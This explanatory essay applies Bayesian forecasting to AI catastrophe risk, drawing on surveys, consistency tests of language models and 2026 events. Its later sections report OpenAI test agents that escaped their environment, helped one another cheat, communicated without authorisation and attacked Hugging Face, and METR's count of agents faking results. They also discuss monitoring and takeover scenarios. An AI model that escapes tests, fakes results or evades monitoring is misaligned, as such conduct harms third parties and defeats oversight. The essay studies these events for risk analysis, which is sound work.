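In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* reports how they divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option, on the assumption that AI had caused an existential catastrophe:

- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes powerful enough to dominate the world (the "Superintelligence" scenario).
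- Several AI systems that seek influence fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- AI makes a war between humans catastrophic.
- People deliberately misuse AI.

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other scenarios". The means were between 15% and 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other scenarios". An equal split among six options would give each 16.7%, so the averages look very much like an ignorance prior.

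However, 96% of the respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less, so almost none of them can have divided the probability equally. Every scenario also received 70% or more from at least one person. The averages are close to equal mainly because strong, opposite opinions balanced out. A weaker pull towards equal shares could still have affected everyone. This is plausible because respondents were unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). Only an experiment with different lists could show how large the effect was.

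The "other scenarios" option also had the highest median. These researchers took the possibility of missing pathways more seriously than the experiments' participants did. Some described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which nobody had written about publicly. The fault-tree experiments suggest that even 20% could be too low, but there is no complete list of AI catastrophes to check it against.

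These answers are shares of catastrophe, so they can't show whether the total is high or low. The survey did ask about one change over time, and 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett point out that respondents may have come to think other scenarios were more likely to happen first, rather than finding a sudden takeover less plausible in itself. The competing-risks examples have the same ambiguity, and without each respondent's total, nobody can tell whether their overall concern rose or fell.

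The survey's definitions also caused problems. It counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently. As a commenter pointed out, this includes a nuclear war that an aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built it in time. The survey's creators confirmed that they had meant to include such cases but agreed that respondents might not have realised. They also acknowledged problems with how exclusive the scenarios were. Two respondents who classified the same mixed future under different scenarios would appear to disagree about the risks, even if they differed only in how they labelled that future.

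### Why medians don't add up

The same survey shows that adding medians can give a misleading total. Three of its scenarios involve misaligned AI systems taking control, and each had a median of at most 12.5%, so the three medians add up to no more than 37.5%. But when the researchers added each respondent's own answers for these scenarios, the median of those sums was 50%. The medians for all six options add up to at most 82.5%, although the options were supposed to cover every case.

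This happens because the person with the median estimate for one pathway usually doesn't have the median estimate for another. Suppose three forecasters each give 30% to a different one of three mutually exclusive pathways and 1% to the other two. The median for every pathway is 1%, so the medians add up to 3%, but each forecaster's total is 32%.

Medians can also show the wrong direction of change. The next table gives illustrative probabilities for two mutually exclusive pathways before and after some news.

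| | Takeover | Slow loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1% → 6% | 9% → 2% | 10% → 8% |
| Second forecaster | 9% → 2% | 1% → 6% | 10% → 8% |
| Third forecaster | 5% → 6% | 5% → 6% | 10% → 12% |
| Median | 5% → 6% | 5% → 6% | 10% → 8% |
| Mean | 5% → 4.7% | 5% → 4.7% | 10% → 9.3% |

Both pathway medians rise, but the median total falls. This could not happen with one person's consistent probabilities, because the pathways are exclusive and their probabilities add up to the total. The mean total always equals the sum of the pathway means, but means are more sensitive to extreme answers, which is why surveys of small probabilities usually report medians.

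In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of both total risk and the risk from individual causes. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave a median of 1% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause. Their medians for AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens were 0.38%, 0.074% and 0.01%, which add up to less than half of their median total. The median expert put the total at 6%, and the median AI expert put extinction from AI at 3%.

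The gap may come partly from unlisted causes, partly from inconsistency, and partly from the arithmetic of medians, so it doesn't show that superforecasters put more than half the danger on unlisted causes. Telling these explanations apart requires each person's own answers. The tournament also treated AI as a single cause, so it doesn't show how the AI pathways combine. Both the tournament and the 2020 survey took place before ChatGPT, so they are best read as history, not as a guide to what forecasters think now.

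A survey designed to show how the total should move would ask each person for four probabilities: each of two pathways, both together, and at least one. It would then ask for the same four assuming a particular result appears, and again assuming it doesn't. Adding the probability of the result itself makes thirteen numbers per person, which may be why surveys seldom do this. But researchers could then check whether each respondent's answers satisfy the addition identity and conservation of expected evidence. They could also see whether people who disagree about which way the total moves disagree about the pathways or about the overlap.

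### Do language models give consistent totals?

Researchers can test the consistency of language models on a large scale because the models will answer long lists of questions. For *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues took questions from forecasting sites and news articles and combined them into related sets, such as A, B, "A and B" and "A or B". They asked a model about each question separately, using 500 sets for each of ten consistency rules.

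Four of the rules correspond to formulas for the total. The table gives the share of sets in which OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, broke each rule by more than a fixed threshold.

| Rule | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% |
| P(A or B) is within the Fréchet bounds | 48% | 48% |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B without A) | 60% | 63% |
| P(A) is the average of its values if B does and doesn't occur | 47% | 45% |

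The threshold, which corresponds to giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%, allows for some random variation between answers. The test is stricter for rare events because it measures how much money a trader could be sure of making by betting against the model's answers. Under Paleka and colleagues' formula, a model that gave an event 1% and its opposite 96% would also fail, even though the two add up to 97%.

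The failures on the Fréchet bounds are the most striking. In nearly half the sets, o1-mini's total for "A or B" was well outside the range that its own probabilities for A and B allowed, whatever the dependence between them. But o1-mini is now an old model, so these results show that such errors can happen, not how often current models make them.

Consistency would be a useful test for forecasts of AI catastrophe, since nobody can wait to see whether they come true. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.85 for the ten consistency rules combined. The correlation was highest, at up to 0.92, for the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities. Results were mixed for the rules about "A or B". For P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B without A), the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.77, depending on the questions and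 on how the researchers measured inconsistency. For the addition identity it was never above 0.25, and for the Fréchet bounds it was weakly positive on questions from forecasting sites and negative on questions from news articles. The comparison covered only a few models, and part of the correlation may exist because better models are better at both forecasting and staying consistent.

A forecaster can pass several of these tests without knowing anything. Answering 50% to every question satisfies the addition identity, because both sides add up to 100%, and stays within the Fréchet bounds. It fails the third rule in the table, which would require 50% to equal 100%.

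Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a model more consistent by generating related questions and adjusting its answers until they agreed. The model did better on the consistency rules used in the adjustment. It didn't reliably do better on other rules or forecast more accurately, so probabilities adjusted this way can add up and still be wrong.

Small inconsistencies matter when measuring how evidence changes the total, because the change is often small. In the table of 1,000 futures, news of gradual progress raised the total only from 17% to 18%. Suppose a model's estimates for the pathways and the overlap match the table exactly, but its direct estimates of the total are 18% before the news and 17.5% after it. Each total is within one point of the table's figure, but together they imply that the risk fell, while the model's other estimates imply that it rose. Averaging the answers from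 many repeated queries would remove random errors of this size, but not a bias that depends on how the question describes the catastrophe.

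## Observations of real AI systems put through the calculation

When a forecaster applies the weighted-likelihood test to real AI news, the hardest number to judge is usually the likelihood of the news given no catastrophe. It can help to first calculate the break-even likelihood, the value at which the total probability of catastrophe would stay the same. For exclusive pathways, this is their weighted average likelihood. The forecaster then only has to judge whether the true value is higher or lower. The events below are real, but all the probabilities and likelihoods are illustrative.

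### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents helped one another cheat on the test and that 700 of them joined the attack.

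OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

The incident bears most directly on loss of control, since no human told the agents to attack Hugging Face. It also bears on misuse, because people could deliberately use agents with the same skills. Suppose loss of control starts at 6% and misuse at 4%, and the incident has a likelihood of 0.8 if loss of control is coming and 0.5 if misuse is. The break-even likelihood is

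0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68.

**The total rises only if the likelihood of the incident given no catastrophe is below 0.68.**

| Likelihood given no catastrophe | Loss of control (was 6%) | Misuse (was 4%) | Total (was 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 7.9% | 3.3% | 11.2% |
| 0.68 | 7.1% | 2.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.75 | 6.5% | 2.7% | 9.2% |

Loss of control becomes more likely in every row, including the one where the total falls.

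Only the ratios between these likelihoods affect the results, so it doesn't matter that nobody would have given an 80% chance to 700 agents attacking this particular company in this particular week. If the exact event is a thousand times less likely under every hypothesis, the likelihoods become 0.0008 and 0.0005, the break-even value becomes 0.00068, and the results are the same. But the forecaster must use the same description of the event under every hypothesis. Comparing the likelihood of "a coordinated attack by 700 agents" under one hypothesis with that of "some kind of AI incident" under another would be meaningless.

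The likelihoods are also judgements on which reasonable people could differ. If the likelihood is anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9 given loss of control and from 0.3 to 0.7 given misuse, the break-even value lies between 0.48 and 0.82. A forecaster who puts the likelihood given no catastrophe at 0.3 can still be sure that the total rises, but one who puts it at 0.65 can't tell whether the total rises or falls.

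### The chance of an effective response

A catastrophe might be avoided because AI was never very dangerous, or because it was dangerous and people responded in time. Warning shots should be common in the second case, partly because they prompt people to respond.

Suppose the 90% for no catastrophe consists of 60% for "never very dangerous", where the incident has a likelihood of 0.5, and 30% for "effective response", where it has a likelihood of 0.9. The weighted average is 0.63, a little below the break-even value. The incident then raises loss of control from 6% to 7.5% and an effective response from 30% to 42%, but the total probability of catastrophe rises only from 10% to 10.7%. Most of the probability gained by loss of control and effective response comes from the hypothesis that AI was never very dangerous.

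The training pause is further evidence. Suppose a pause after such an incident has a likelihood of 0.4 if loss of control is coming, 0.5 if misuse is coming, 0.8 if an effective response is coming, and 0.4 if AI was never very dangerous. Its break-even likelihood is 0.43, and its average likelihood given no catastrophe is 0.59. The pause therefore lowers the total probability of catastrophe from 10.7% to 8.0%, which makes the incident and the pause together mildly good news.

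In the earlier hypothetical example, a pause raised the total probability of catastrophe because it revealed that alignment was hard. Here the incident had already revealed much of that difficulty, so the pause is mainly evidence about how a developer reacts to it.

OpenAI says it moved staff to security and alignment work and now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. But one company's temporary pause falls far short of an effective response by the world. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development in September, and that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. A forecaster who thinks companies would pause briefly after an embarrassment in any kind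 of world should leave the total at 10.7%.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas the developer of a closed model controls access to it. If open-weight models are only slightly behind closed ones, more people can misuse powerful AI, but a small group will find it harder to monopolise. Changing the lag could therefore raise one of these risks while lowering the other.

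Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index of general capabilities, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a more recent estimate, from October 2026.

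| Estimate | Capabilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, 2025 models | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

These figures support the claim that the lag is short, but not that it is steadily shrinking. Epoch's estimate of the lag in general capabilities grew by about a month, and its cyber estimate comes from different tests than AISI's. A short lag and a shrinking lag are different observations with different likelihoods, so the forecaster has to choose which to put through the calculation.

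Suppose misuse starts at 4% and concentration of power at 3%, with no other pathways, and a short lag has a likelihood of 0.8 if misuse is coming and 0.3 if concentration of power is. The break-even likelihood is

(0.04 × 0.8 + 0.03 × 0.3) / 0.07 = 0.59.

If a short lag has a likelihood of 0.5 given no catastrophe, misuse rises to 6.3%, concentration of power falls to 1.8%, and the total rises from 7% to 8.1%. A second forecaster who starts with misuse at 2% and concentration of power at 5% has a break-even likelihood of 0.44, so the same likelihoods for the lag lower this forecaster's total from 7% to 6.3%.

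Both results assume the forecaster has learned for certain that the lag is short, but published estimates are weaker evidence. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two relative to private benchmarks. If the estimates raise the first forecaster's probability of a short lag from 51% to only 80%, the trade-off formula gives a total of 7.7% instead of 8.1%.

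The lag between release dates may also understate how far ahead the leading companies are. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that companies often use new models internally before releasing them. If a company uses a model for three months before release, an open-weight model that matches it four months after release arrives seven months after the company began using its own. Even a short lag between releases might therefore do little to prevent a seizure of power that depends on having the best systems for a few months.

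For misuse, the capabilities of open-weight models matter more than the length of their lag. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. A forecaster who expects them to match those jumps has more reason to give misuse a high probability than one who expects them to stall, even if both accept a lag of four to seven months.

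*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output, because it leaves out who would attack, what they would target and how the harm would follow.

The same facts about open-weight models can also affect how likely the evidence would be if no catastrophe occurs. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that such systems can stop millions more attacks. Henry Papadatos of the risk research group SaferAI, one of Touzet's co-authors, calls this overstated, because attackers can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A short lag is fairly likely in a world that stays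 safe if Delangue is right, but less likely if Papadatos is, in which case observing a short lag is more likely to raise the total probability of catastrophe.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

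Steady progress could produce a jump from 1% to 26% in six months, even though the jump looks abrupt. Suppose the difficulty of research tasks follows a bell curve, and Claude's ability to lead them improves by the same amount every month. If Claude can lead the easiest 1% of tasks in February and the easiest 26% in August, the same monthly improvement would bring the share to 85% by the following February. The share rises quickly because many tasks are of middling difficulty.

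Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how fast AI is progressing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but progress need not have sped up by the same factor. In Epoch's index, the best scores rose by 8 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to GPT-5 that August, and by another 8 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The first rise took under six months and the second over eight, so the index showed no doubling of the pace by then. But most of the increase in Claude's share came after March, so a later comparison would be more informative.

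Suppose such a comparison finds that AI has not caused a sustained doubling of progress. This finding and the rising share of AI-led research affect the probabilities of sudden takeover (6%) and slow loss of influence (4%) differently. A rising share is likely before either pathway, because it could lead to a sudden jump in capabilities and is also an example of people handing decisions to machines. Its likelihood might be, say, 0.7 if a takeover is coming and 0.6 if the slow loss is. The absence of a doubling is evidence mainly against a takeover. Suppose its likelihood, given the rising share, is 0.4 if a takeover is coming and 0.8 if the slow loss is.

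The break-even likelihood is 0.66 for the first finding alone and 0.36 for the pair. In the next table, the first finding has a likelihood of 0.5 given no catastrophe, and the second then has a likelihood of 0.8.

| | Takeover | Slow loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either finding | 6.0% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude leads 26% of research | 8.1% | 4.7% | 12.8% |
| And progress has not doubled | 4.2% | 4.8% | 9.1% |

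The first finding alone would raise the total by almost three points, but both together would lower it by almost one. The slow loss starts out less likely than the takeover but ends up more likely.

Other figures from the same Anthropic report bear more directly on the slow loss. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. According to Mint, one monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of their activity a week for further automated review, and humans look at about 50 of the most serious. This could show that oversight is working efficiently or that people already see only a small fraction of what the agents do. Choosing between these readings requires likelihoods that the figures alone don't provide.

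CSET expects this kind of disagreement to last because the competing views rest on different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not resolve whether automation will speed up progress. A forecaster who thinks the last few tasks that still need people will limit the pace can accept a figure of 26%, or even 85%, and still expect slow progress. Another may think that progress accelerates well before full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that possibility.

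### Reports that companies choose to make

Forecasters usually learn of an incident from a report, and the likelihood of a report depends on the company's decision to publish as well as on the incident.

Suppose only the developer knows about an incident, and its likelihoods are those from the Hugging Face example, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. A forecaster who ignores the developer's decision to publish raises the total to 11.2%. But developers may be more open in worlds that stay safe. If they would report the incident 80% of the time when no catastrophe is coming and 50% of the time otherwise, the likelihoods of the report are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.48. The last of these, the likelihood if no catastrophe is coming, is above the break-even value of 0.34, so the report lowers the total to 7.3%. If reckless developers were more open instead, the report would raise the total by more than the incident itself.

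OpenAI had little choice about whether the Hugging Face attack became public, because Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI acknowledged its part. But OpenAI influenced what outsiders could check. Greenblatt says the agreement with the company limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and that almost all the data came from 7–13 July. The investigators accepted no payment and, according to the full report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), spent six days at OpenAI. They didn't assess its safeguards or its plans to fix them. The independent evidence is therefore mostly about loss of control, while the evidence for an effective response comes mostly from OpenAI.

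A change in reporting policy can also look like a change in AI behaviour. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that OpenAI promised in September to publish regular accounts of unexpected AI behaviour and released six at once. Six simultaneous reports would be alarming if companies always reported such behaviour immediately. Under the new policy, they were likely whether or not the behaviour had become more common.

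### Forty-four incidents, or a few causes

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. If each incident were 1.2 times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't, and the incidents were independent given either outcome, a forecaster would multiply the odds of catastrophe by 1.2 forty-four times, raising the total probability from 10% to 99.7%. If the incidents came from only four underlying causes, and further incidents from the same cause added no evidence, the forecaster would multiply by 1.2 only four times, and the total would rise to 18.7%.

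The incidents must fall somewhere between complete independence and complete repetition, but the difference between the two is so large that counting incidents is useless without knowing their causes. OpenAI found that two of the behaviours behind the July attack, complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents, had become more common during a single training run. The 700 agents also don't count as 700 separate pieces of evidence, since most ran on the same model and they influenced one another. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI later called some other incidents separate from this one. Separate incidents can still share a cause, such as similar training methods.

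Dramatic failures also tend to get too much weight. People remember that 700 agents joined the attack more easily than that about 500 of those on the message board did not, or that some refused on ethical grounds. Vivid details can make a pathway seem more probable, as the experiments behind support theory found. A forecaster can reduce this effect by asking how many tests there were for each failure. In August, Anthropic's monitor blocked over 20,000 of its agents' decisions, which sounds much worse than the equivalent rate of about one in 47,000. Neither figure shows how serious the blocked decisions were.

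### A sceptic and a worried reader

Suppose two readers start with a 6% probability of catastrophe from loss of control and 4% from misuse. They accept every published fact about the Hugging Face attack and agree on how likely it was under each pathway. They disagree only about how likely it was if no catastrophe is coming.

| | Sceptic | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood given no catastrophe | 0.80 | 0.40 |
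| Loss of control (was 6%) | 6.1% | 11.2% |
| Misuse (was 4%) | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| Total (was 10%) | 8.6% | 15.9% |

The sceptic sees this as an accident in an unusual test. OpenAI had asked the agents to find security flaws, turned off safeguards that its customers' models have, and set some tasks that may have had no solution. Fortune (2026) reported that the company said the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make such behaviour over 100 times rarer. The sceptic thinks an accident like this would very probably happen along the way even in a world that learns to manage AI safely.

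The worried reader thinks that in a world on course for safety, OpenAI would probably have caught the problem earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. One of its teams had seen agents using the message board and the internet in late May. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running such monitoring on these tests. For the worried reader, it is enough that a leading developer had the right tool and hadn't switched it on, even if the agents weren't malicious.

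Their disagreement can grow as they consider the other observations. Suppose the sceptic finds the short open-weight lag and Claude's share of research slightly reassuring, and multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 0.9 for each. The worried reader multiplies them by 1.2 and 1.3. The sceptic's total falls to 7.1%, and the worried reader's rises to 22.8%. Both may have moved too far, because multiplying treats the three observations as independent, when rapid improvement in AI capabilities contributed to all of them.

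Another incident, this time with the usual safeguards switched on, would test the sceptic's position. Suppose its likelihood were 0.5 if a loss-of-control catastrophe is coming and 0.3 if a misuse catastrophe is coming. Starting from the sceptic's total of 8.6% after the July attack, the break-even likelihood would be 0.44, meaning the total would stay the same if the incident were that likely given no catastrophe. A sceptic who blames the July attack on missing safeguards should put the likelihood given no catastrophe well below 0.44, and would therefore have to raise the total if the incident happened.
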